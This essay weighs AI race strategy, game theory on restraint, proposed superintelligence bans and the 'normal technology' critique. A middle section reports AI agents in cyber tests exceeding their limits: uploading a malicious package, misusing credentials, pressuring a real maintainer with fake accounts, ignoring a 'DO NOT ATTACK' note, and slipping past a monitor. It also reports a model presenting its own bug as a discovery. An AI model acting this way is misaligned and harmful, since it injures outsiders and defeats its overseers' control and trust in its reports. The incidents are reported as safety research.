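Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take no position on how likely loss of control is. They accept the assumptions of people who want to race and argue that those assumptions count against racing. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb, which a congressional commission had just recommended as a model for AGI. Their argument has six steps:

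1. **Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage.** This requires a sudden jump in capability and a way to defeat nuclear retaliation. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep up or intervene.
2. **States understand this and care most about survival.** Otherwise they would have no reason to race.
3. **A race therefore risks a great-power war.** A rival would see the project as a threat to its existence.
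4. **Losing control would be a disaster for the builder too.** A machine that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could defeat its owner's. A sudden jump in capability also leaves the least time to develop methods of control, and a race draws researchers away from that work.
5. **Even a machine that obeyed would endanger democracy.** The few people who commanded it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup far easier.
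6. **So both states would rather hold back together than race.** Each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

Katzke and Futerman support the third step by considering the ways a state might race without provoking an attack. Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing either. The state might keep its project secret, but the data centers, power use and supply chains would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that stopping for safety would risk losing it. Espionage is a further problem, because the state loses its lead if rivals can steal the work, and they have more reason to attack if they can't.

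This reasoning is effective against Aschenbrenner, who accepts the first two premises. Someone who rejects the first premise can ignore the rest, but also loses the main reason for a crash program. The fifth step would do less to restrain governments, because concentrating power would harm citizens but the leader who decides whether to race might be the one who gains that power.

The sixth step doesn't follow from the danger alone, as an example from Katzke and Futerman shows. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. For a government that cares only about its own survival, they say, Chinese domination and loss of control are equally bad. It would therefore build a superintelligence, because a 10% chance of the worst outcome is better than a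 20% chance. If an agreement with inspections cut the chance that China would build one to 5%, the same government would do better to hold back, even though its view of the technology hadn't changed.

### A race between two states

A simple game shows how high the risk of catastrophe must be to change a state's choice about whether to race. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If one races alone and keeps control, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both race and the winner keeps control, each gets 0 on average, since each has an even chance of winning. Any race also carries a chance *r* of a catastrophe that gives each state −1,000. The table gives the expected payoffs.

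| Chance of catastrophe (*r*) | Both hold back | One races alone | The state that held back while the other raced | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| 5% | 0 | 45 | −145 | −50 |
| 20% | 0 | −120 | −280 | −200 |

Game theorists call an outcome stable if neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. In this game, it is always stable for both states to race. Each then expects −1,000*r*. A state that stopped alone would expect −100 − 900*r*, which is worse for any *r* below 100%, because the other state would keep racing and the danger would remain.

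A state that breaks mutual restraint by racing alone expects 100(1 − *r*) − 1,000*r*, or 100 − 1,100*r*. This is positive when *r* is below 1/11, about 9%, so each state is tempted to cheat. At 5%, both race and each expects −50, although both would have preferred the 0 from mutual restraint. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Above 1/11, a state that cheated would expect to lose, so mutual restraint becomes stable too.

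Katzke and Futerman call a game with these two stable outcomes a trust dilemma. Neither government wants to race, but each will if it expects the other to. To avoid a race, they need enough assurance about each other's behavior, which diplomats and inspectors can work on, but they don't need to become friends or put humanity before the nation.

The assurance they need also depends on *r*. A state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is greater than (1 − *r*)/(10*r*). When *r* is 10%, this threshold is 90%, which few arms control agreements could meet. It drops to 40% when *r* is 20%, and to 10% when *r* is 50%. Katzke and Futerman use different illustrative payoffs, which imply that a state needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back. That supports their view that inspections could be far from perfect, but only for governments that already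 think a race would be terrible.

To avoid a race, both governments have to consider the danger high. If Washington puts it at 20% and Beijing at 5%, Beijing will race, since it expects to gain 45. Washington will then race as well, even though it considers the race reckless, because it expects −200 from racing and −280 from holding back. Scientific exchange about the risks is therefore part of the diplomacy, and each side has to believe that the other's warnings are sincere.

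### How the threshold moves

The 9% threshold depends on the values assigned to the prize and the catastrophe. It would fall to about 1% if the catastrophe were worth −10,000, and rise to 50% if the catastrophe were only as bad as coming second, as in Katzke and Futerman's example. They still conclude that restraint is stable, because they assume that states want security rather than dominance. A state that wants security would gain little from winning that it didn't already have under mutual restraint, so even a small risk would deter it. Someone who looks forward to a permanent victory for democracy, as Amodei did in 2024, sees a larger prize and will accept more danger to get it.

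The game also assumes that a lone racer runs the same risk as two competitors. But competition might make both sides careless, so that the risk is 10% if one races and 20% if both do. A state facing a racing rival then expects −200 if it races too and −190 if it stays out, so it is no longer stable for both to race. A government that understood this would hold back even without a treaty, accepting second place to avoid making a catastrophe more likely.

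*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller model in which one state may be ahead, second place may be more or less tolerable, and nobody is sure superintelligence is possible. It identifies four kinds of situation. In the first, both states race whatever the other does, and in the second, both pause whatever the other does. The third is the trust dilemma. In the fourth, called "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard sees a chance to overtake it. This fourth situation complicates Aschenbrenner's hope that a leading country could safely use some of its lead to work on safety.

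Their model assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe in a race. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt that superintelligence is possible, a mutual pause is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Above about 8.9 times, pausing is best even if the rival races. The payoffs in the simpler game correspond to a ratio of 4.5, between these two thresholds, where a state should pause only if it trusts its rival to do the same. More doubt about whether superintelligence is possible lowers both thresholds, because a state gives up less by pausing if there may be nothing to win.

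A state that pauses in this model can still win, but more slowly and with full precautions. We can therefore learn more from the model about when states would choose caution than about whether they would obey a ban.

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. They report that the median researcher puts the chance of human extinction at around 5%, but that between 38% and 51% see at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale. These estimates fall on both sides of 1/11, so a government that believed the median researcher would be in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that believed the more worried researchers would be in a trust dilemma that only very good inspections could solve. The researchers were also estimating the risk from AI in general rather than from a race.

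Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, citing Britain's 2023 safety summit, the government institutes that now test AI, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But official concern can also fall. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in 2026 he called fears of catastrophe a conspiracy to help China.

### A ban would need governments

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. The institute's own polling found that 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until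 it is demonstrably safe. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the institute, say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports this finding, but that poll, from 2023, covered a different question, whether AI posed risks to humanity, and 61% thought it did.

The usual criticism is that a ban would disarm the side that obeyed it. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a path toward superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment. It warned that an American ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In the two-state game, the criticism holds for a ban by one country, since a state that holds back alone always does worse than if it had raced too. It applies to a ban that both countries join only if they can't check compliance well enough.

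A month later, MIRI's researchers proposed such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People would keep today's safe AI applications, and development could resume when it no longer carried the risk of catastrophe. Verification is central to the design because the parties wouldn't trust one another.

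These critics can reject the priority claim, the view that rivalry between states should come before other concerns, but their proposed treaty still depends on statecraft. It would require the United States to give up a lead that its government considers vital, and China to stop trying to overtake it. Only governments could pass the laws, inspect each other's facilities and bring other countries in. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not yet exist.

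The ban on research is perhaps the hardest part to enforce. A large training run needs a building full of chips, but a small group could work on a better training method with much less equipment. Such a method could also make the limits on training obsolete, since developers would need less computing power to reach the same capability.

People who want a ban disagree about how much force it would need. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also allow for such strikes under MAIM, but Yudkowsky's would enforce an agreement that also bound the states carrying them out. Katzke and Futerman think enforcement would rarely be necessary, because no rational state would build superintelligence if it had even limited trust that others weren't building it. Fear of the conflict that would result from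 building it might deter the rest.

They are probably too optimistic, since their argument works only for governments that already see the danger as they do. Penalties could keep other governments from racing. Suppose the treaty's members could reduce the payoff from cheating by 60, through sanctions, a cutoff of chips or the threat of an attack. The payoff from racing alone would then be 40 − 1,100*r*, and restraint would be stable if governments put *r* above about 3.6%, down from 9%. A government that accepted the median researcher's estimate of 5% would then keep the agreement. Enforcement can therefore partly replace fear of AI, although attacking a nuclear-armed state would be as dangerous under a treaty as under MAIM.

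Katzke and Futerman also think a ban on superintelligence would be easier to verify than limits on AI in general. States find arms control hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and when it is already part of ordinary life, because inspections then reveal too much. Both conditions apply to AI as a whole. A superintelligence project would need unusually large data centers, and no economy would yet depend on its product. They concede this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or train with far fewer chips.

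### How well developers control present systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published its findings on four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was told to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network and that there was no internet access, but someone had mistakenly left a connection open when setting up the tests. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released products.

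In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store from which most Python programmers download software. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic accepted this as the explanation in July, but changed its mind after rerunning the model from points in the record with clearer signs that the internet was real. In those reruns, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

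Anthropic found that the models reasoned with bias, reading the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned one, and a search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no other case as serious. But its tests before release had given no warning of misbehavior this severe, and it could not find a single root cause. One of its monitors would have missed the incident, flagging only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as not real. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when the reasoning was removed.

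In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Mythos 5, which was used in 43 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

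The institute then replayed the attack in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the notes the model relied on to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. As they added more, Mythos 5 became more likely to say, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that an attack would cause harm.

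### Whether fixing each model is enough

Developers can reply that they found these failures and reduced them. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios in which attacking an outsider was one way to finish a task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Among later Claude models, Opus 5 did so in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. Anthropic's own reconstruction shows a smaller fall, from 82% of runs with a severely harmful action for Mythos 5 to about a third for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's auditing program was used to provoke bad behavior, which probably raised all three figures. The company also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, and that its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught attacks of this kind.

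This is real progress, but the evidence for it has a serious flaw. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test of its behavior in only 2% of runs, while the later Claude models suspected this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognizing a test. Attempts by OpenAI's models instead rose, from none for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's figure is hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

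The incidents support part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about superintelligence. They show that training can produce a model that will break limits its developers wanted it to respect, even when it can state those limits correctly, and that the developers may not find out before release. Anthropic found that in the PyPI attack, Mythos 5 couldn't open an email account without a phone number, so it went looking for cryptocurrency to buy one. This is a small example of an ordinary goal leading a machine to seek resources nobody offered it. But the goal was still the one it had been given, and nothing in either investigation shows a model with hidden aims of its own or a wish to escape human control. The failures also occurred in artificial tests with the models' safeguards switched off.

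Success at correcting weaker models is also limited evidence about whether anyone could correct a superintelligence. Anthropic could fix Mythos 5's successors because people noticed the failure, survived it and controlled the next round of training. Yudkowsky and Soares are describing a machine that could prevent all three. Still, the repairs suggest that developers may learn a good deal about control before they build such a machine, especially if progress is slow enough for them to apply each lesson to the next model.

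No one can calculate *r* from these tests, because the results are compatible with both a 2% and a 50% chance of catastrophe. In the two-state game, the best choice at 2% is the opposite of the best choice at 50%. Without relying on an exact figure, Anthropic concludes that alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities advance, and it supports a coordinated and verifiable effort to pace frontier development. A company can slow its own work, but it can't inspect a foreign competitor's data centers to see whether that competitor has slowed down too.

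## Researchers who say the framing misdescribes AI and serves the industry

Defenders of mutual sabotage and supporters of a ban disagree about what to do, but both expect superintelligence to be unlike any earlier technology. Other researchers doubt that it will be. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI is a powerful technology of a familiar kind that will change societies over decades. Meredith Whittaker, Lucy Suchman and James O'Sullivan object that talk of superhuman machines helps the companies that sell AI.

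Either view could be right without the other. Whether the people warning of superintelligence have something to sell does not determine how slowly AI will spread or whether superintelligence is two years away. The critics also disagree with one another. Audrey Watters rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters 2026), a November 2026 talk in a series of critical perspectives on AI in education, while Narayanan and Kapoor describe themselves as "enthusiastic early adopters of AI".

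### How a capability becomes an effect

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people and institutions will shape AI's effects, as they shaped those of earlier technologies, and that it is a mistake to treat AI as something like "a separate species". They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so their use of "normal" includes technologies with major effects.

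They separate three things that people often lump together as AI progress. *Methods* are what researchers invent, such as large language models. *Applications* are products that make a method useful. *Diffusion* is the spread of those products into ordinary use, including the changes people make to get value from them. Narayanan illustrates the stages with one example in his slides on *AI as Normal Technology* for a World Bank conference. The language model is the method and an AI code editor is the product. Diffusion starts with individuals using the editor to make simple apps and ends with people adapting to software closely tailored to each user.

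Each stage of AI development and adoption has its own speed limit. A lab can release a better model within months, but workers take longer to change their habits, and some changes to organizations and laws need many parties to agree. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

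Factory electrification is the classic case. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but factories did not electrify quickly until after 1914–17, as Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee. Owners had arranged their buildings around one large engine, which drove every machine through belts. To gain much from electricity, they had to redesign the factory.

Weapons face similar delays. Suppose a new missile takes ten years, three to design and seven to build prototypes, test them, set up a factory and train crews. If AI cut the design time to nothing, the missile would still take seven years. To fit a decade of progress into one year, as Aschenbrenner expects, AI would have to shrink those seven years to one. He could answer that robots and simulations will do this, but then his forecast depends on factories and test ranges as much as on how intelligent the AI is.

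Slow diffusion can reverse a lead. If the United States developed a useful military AI in 2027 but its forces took nine years to use it well, they would be ready in 2036. If China copied it in 2029 and needed only five years, its forces would be ready in 2034. Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework was influenced by Jeffrey Ding, who studies how the gap between invention and diffusion affects competition between states. A government that accepted their framework would still treat AI as a matter of power, but it would worry less about who had the best model and more about whose economy and army had learned to use a good one.

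### Why they doubt that superintelligence is a useful target

In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor think the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence confuse the debate. They replace these concepts with *capability*, what a system can do, and *power*, its ability to change the world. An AI might choose investments better than any banker, but it can move only the money that the bank lets it move. The title of Narayanan's episode of The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), sums up the distinction. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organizations to keep most of the control, and a growing share of human work to consist of directing AI.

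*AI as Normal Technology* calls superintelligent AI "incoherent as usually conceptualized", and the guide says it is incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Narayanan and Kapoor object partly to the comparison with people, whose abilities they say are not fixed by biology because many of them come from tools. A better AI therefore also makes the people it competes against more capable, provided they can use it.

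They also doubt that more intelligence always brings a large advantage. In chess a machine can win through sheer computation, but they think good human forecasters already come close to the best prediction the evidence allows. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If machines came to beat such teams by a wide margin, this part of their case would fail, but their argument about diffusion would not.

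"AGI is not a milestone", a post in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, says that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. If so, a strategy of stopping a rival at the threshold has no definite point at which to act. MIRI reached a similar conclusion about red lines, but because it fears that a lab could pass the dangerous point before anyone noticed.

The danger could still be real even though the boundary is unclear. A government can recognize an invasion force at its border without knowing exactly how many soldiers make one. The distinction between capability and power also assumes that a capable machine will stay within the permissions people give it. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without first giving it the right values, and that controlling it this way "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

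Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents of 2026 are a fair test of that claim. Closing an internet connection left open by mistake would have prevented the break-ins, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on controls outside the model. But one of the best-equipped companies in the field made the mistake, and one of its monitors would have missed the worst attack. Although these models were far from superintelligent, controlling them was harder than the guide suggests.

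### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading by tracking chips and guarding model weights. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. They think nonproliferation is nearly unenforceable because so many people know how to build these models, and that it leaves safety dependent on a few gatekeepers, so a single leak could undo it. They want institutions that can react quickly instead of policies that rely on predicting each harm, because technologies affect society in ways few people foresee.

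A recent experiment illustrates their point. Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress, asked the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to attack the web browser Firefox. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the model built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. It found the flaws by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Anyone can download GLM 5.3, so guarding its weights is no longer an option. Getting the fixes to users faster would protect them whichever model an attacker used.

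Nonproliferation still has some value. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. If American companies keep their strongest models secure, defenders have roughly that long to find and fix flaws before models with similar abilities become publicly available. Nonproliferation and defense work better together than either does alone.

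The Firefox case is also a problem for the argument about diffusion. An attacker needs one computer and no one's approval, while the defenders must change how millions of machines get their updates. Slow institutions therefore hold back the defense more than the attack. They might also hold back a terrorist group, or an army that cared little about accidents, less than those defending against it. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that defenders can also use AI to search their own software for flaws first, but that helps only if they can install the repairs in time.

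People can prefer resilience and still support regulating AI. A reviewer on Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss new work, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms, such as deepfakes, lost jobs and environmental damage.

### What they have revised

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis since April 2025 more than their main claim. In the guide, published that September, they said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, because many readers had taken "normal" to mean unimportant or predictable. They had first attributed the feeling that AI was spreading uniquely fast to a cognitive bias, but now thought it had a real cause, because new abilities reach everyone at once and people must constantly decide whether to use them. They thought this had probably sped up diffusion slightly.

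The more important change concerns AI that improves itself. The 2025 guide said that the field was "nowhere close" to this, and that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence anyway, because the main obstacles lay outside the AI itself. A footnote added that the guide's whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if developers achieved self-improvement. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) made that condition part of the thesis, saying the framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as self-improvement occurred. He said people should take the possibility seriously, but still denied that any achievement in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

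Four months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They called advanced AI transformative and said that adapting to it would take "dramatic institutional change". The lab will study the prospects for AI self-improvement and the pace of diffusion. They still expect human and organizational change to set the speed, and they want resilience to become central to safety policy, with alignment as one defense among several.

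These revisions make the thesis easier to defend but less useful as an argument against Aschenbrenner or Hendrycks, whose strategies are meant for the discontinuity that Narayanan now sets aside. A government would need to know how likely that discontinuity is, and the framework gives no estimate.

### Slow change against fast models

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of how much real work AI can do. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean a model could take over the task. In October the best two models averaged 65%, meaning a manager would have rejected or revised the work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran an experiment with too low a limit on how much the models it was testing could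 write, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra reported this as an important discovery about the models.

Newer models failed too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of the six met Epoch's employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of capabilities. Hong and colleagues point out that work below that standard can still help, but a person has to check it and fix each mistake.

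This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between scoring well on a benchmark and being a useful worker, but AI has already closed that gap for at least one kind of work. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops the tasks AI can do, AI will tend to fail those that remain.

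Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3%. He ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the extra investment, which had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Roughly one percentage point of that paid for imported equipment, which doesn't add to American output. When he included the rise in share prices that accompanied the boom, the effect grew to about 0.6%.

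Furman's estimate covers the effect of spending on AI and leaves out any productivity gain from using it. The simulation would have produced about the same result if companies had spent the same money on data centers that nobody used. On productivity, Furman says only that the signs are "debatable and not large". That remark supports the slow-change thesis more directly than his estimate does.

Other evidence on productivity supports the same conclusion. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve find that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI little or not at all. They think the recent rise in productivity mostly began before today's AI, although they expect large and lasting effects later. In an interview with the Chinese news outlet Yicai, published in Feng's *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?* (2026),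 Furman said he expected output per hour to grow by about 2.5% a year, up from 1.5%, and not by the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for. After ten years, output per hour would be 28% higher at his rate and about 160% higher at theirs.

The models are improving much faster than any of these economic figures. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's capabilities index in November, compared with 166 for Fable 5.1. The computing capacity added each quarter is about two and a half times the amount added in the same quarter a year earlier. In six months the best models went from struggling with Slay the Spire, a hard strategy game, to winning more than 90% of games at its basic difficulty.

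Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. They are right that access is a poor measure of use. In 2025 they noted that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after the first one was released. But Stewart (2026), in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and that its price for a given level of performance is falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology. Both findings concern diffusion, so they are stronger evidence against the prediction of slow effects than another benchmark record would be.

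The economic evidence so far fits slow change, but it can't show that change will stay slow. A technology that will transform the economy in 2030 could look the same in 2026 as one that will take until 2060. A LessWrong post, *AI is not normal technology*, makes this objection to the essay. Its author accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies, and wants the West to keep control of AI's direction.

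National averages may also miss what happens inside frontier labs, where strategists expect the danger to begin. A lab can use its own model for research without retraining a profession or waiting for a regulator. Stewart reports that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is soaring. A lab could automate much of its research while hospitals and factories were still deciding what to buy. Its new designs would still have to pass through the slower stages outside the lab before they became weapons or products, except where software alone could do damage.

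### The argument from interests

Whittaker and Suchman reviewed *The Age of AI* in The American Prospect (2021). Whittaker was then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, and Suchman is an anthropologist of science and technology. They argued that the book presents AI as superhuman and inevitable and leaves out the workers who sustain it, the research on its limits and the companies that profit from it. In their view, the public can still choose whether to adopt AI, and calling it inevitable hides that choice.

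The review describes three ways in which the book and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's report serve large technology companies:

- They treat the companies' AI and computing power as critical national infrastructure.
- They propose remedies that would enrich the companies and also pay for AI research at leading universities, which gives academics a reason not to object.
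- They make the companies seem too important to the nation for the government to regulate them or break them up.

Whittaker and Suchman considered the third the most important. They wrote when campaigns against facial recognition and for stronger antitrust enforcement were gaining ground, and they thought the book gave the companies a defense.

They paid particular attention to Schmidt. He had run Google and chaired its parent company, Alphabet, and for a decade he had encouraged the military and intelligence agencies to invest in large technology companies' products. His philanthropic venture Schmidt Futures supported positions across the federal government. His commission recommended $40 billion of federal investment in AI. In October 2021, he launched the privately funded Special Competitive Studies Project with many of the same people. He said he modeled it on a project that Kissinger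 led for Nelson Rockefeller in the 1950s, which had argued for much higher military spending.

The reviewers also noticed that most of the book's examples of successful AI came from Google or companies it had bought. An author promoting Google would likely choose such examples, but so would an honest author in 2021, when Google's lab DeepMind had produced several of the field's best results. One of the examples, the protein-structure program AlphaFold, later earned two of its creators a share of a Nobel Prize.

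O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, extends the criticism to people who warn about superintelligence. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), he calls the discussion an "apparatus of power". He argues that when Elon Musk or OpenAI's Sam Altman warns of catastrophe while building the technology, each presents himself as a reluctant guardian whom society can't do without. In his view, that role requires a great deal of capital, little regulation and decisions by a few people. He adds that the discussion draws attention away from people who are already being harmed, such as workers in warehouses where an algorithm directs their every movement.

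O'Sullivan's best evidence is that governments had aimed their firmest measures at the largest models and at future ones. He cites President Biden's 2023 order, which required companies to share safety information about such models, and the British body that became the AI Security Institute. But Trump has since revoked the order and dismissed such warnings. Amodei has asked for stricter regulation, although rules that only rich companies can afford might protect Anthropic from smaller competitors. And the British institute's work on extreme future risks led it to discover a present danger, AI agents acting against real people and organizations in 2026.

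AI Now has made a similar criticism of talk about an arms race with China, saying that large companies use such talk to win public support and resist regulation. Whether it also helps create a race is a separate question.

### What has happened to "brittle" AI

Whittaker and Suchman called AI systems "brittle", meaning they broke down outside the conditions their makers had planned for, and said the book's AI bore no resemblance to anything the companies were building. This is now badly out of date as a description of AI in general. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics. The commentator Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that the researcher Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" because its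 abilities are so broad yet uneven.

Some of the brittleness remains in a different form. In February 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan published work on what they call the capability-reliability gap, the difference between being able to do a task and doing it dependably. A model that fails more than a quarter of its computer tasks may be useful to someone who checks the results, but it couldn't safely run an air defense system unsupervised.

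The political part of the review has held up better. Whittaker and Suchman attributed recent advances to data and computing resources concentrated in a few firms, and a handful of companies still dominate the training of advanced models in the United States. Open-weight models have weakened their dominance somewhat. But AI that works gives the few companies that own it more power, so the critics' concern about concentration has become more serious as their description of the technology has become less accurate.

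### What an author's interest can tell a government

Schmidt's investments and old job may give him a reason to warn about a decisive lead in AI, but they don't show that such a lead is impossible. That has to be judged on the evidence. The critics also have interests in the debate, which don't make them wrong either. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their framework into a book and have founded an organization to study it, and Whittaker helped lead an institute that campaigned on these issues.

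When someone stands to gain from a claim, that justifies giving it less weight if outsiders can't check it, as with a company's private forecast of its next model. It also justifies asking who would gain from each proposed remedy, since the same fear can support very different policies.

| Remedy | Who would probably gain | Who would probably bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public contracts and faster approval for data centers | Cloud companies, chipmakers and frontier labs | Taxpayers and people living nearby |
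| Controls on chip sales to China | American labs and Chinese chipmakers | Nvidia and Chinese labs |
| Strict licensing of frontier models | The public, if the tests work, and labs rich enough to comply | Smaller competitors |
| A verified ban on superintelligence | Anyone the technology would have harmed, and countries that are behind | Frontier labs and their investors |
| Money for resilience | Hospitals, utilities and security companies | Taxpayers |

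The critics' charge fits the first row well but fits a ban poorly, because a ban would stop the labs from building the product their investors are paying for. The charge also doesn't explain why independent researchers such as Bengio and Hinton support a ban.

Schmidt's own later work is a mixed case. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote in 2025, recommends making more chips at home and using more AI in the armed forces, both of which would bring the industry business. But it also recommends that companies accept foreign inspections and leave their data centers exposed to attack, which seem unlikely proposals for someone promoting the industry. Later that year, he and Selina Xu warned against a fixation on AGI in a New York Times op-ed, which Narayanan and Kapoor's guide lists among the articles discussing their essay. Technology companies could profit from that advice too, since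 they also sell existing AI. But the op-ed brought Schmidt closer to Narayanan and Kapoor on what a country should do next, whatever he still believed about superintelligence.

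## Whether a lead in superintelligence would give decisive power

Aschenbrenner's plan for an American lead and the proposal for mutual sabotage both assume that the first state to build superintelligence might overpower all the others. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a position a decisive strategic advantage. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* quotes a definition by which an actor has one when its advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Few leads in history have come close to that. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe in those years.

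A lead in superintelligence would be decisive only if four things were true:

1. One country's AI is clearly ahead of everyone else's.
2. The lead grows, or at least lasts long enough to use.
3. The leader can turn it into military or economic power.
4. That power is enough to overcome a rival's nuclear retaliation.

Someone who gave each step a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the whole chain at about 13%. That is unlikely, but a government that saw a 13% chance of permanent subjection would still have reason to take large risks to prevent it.

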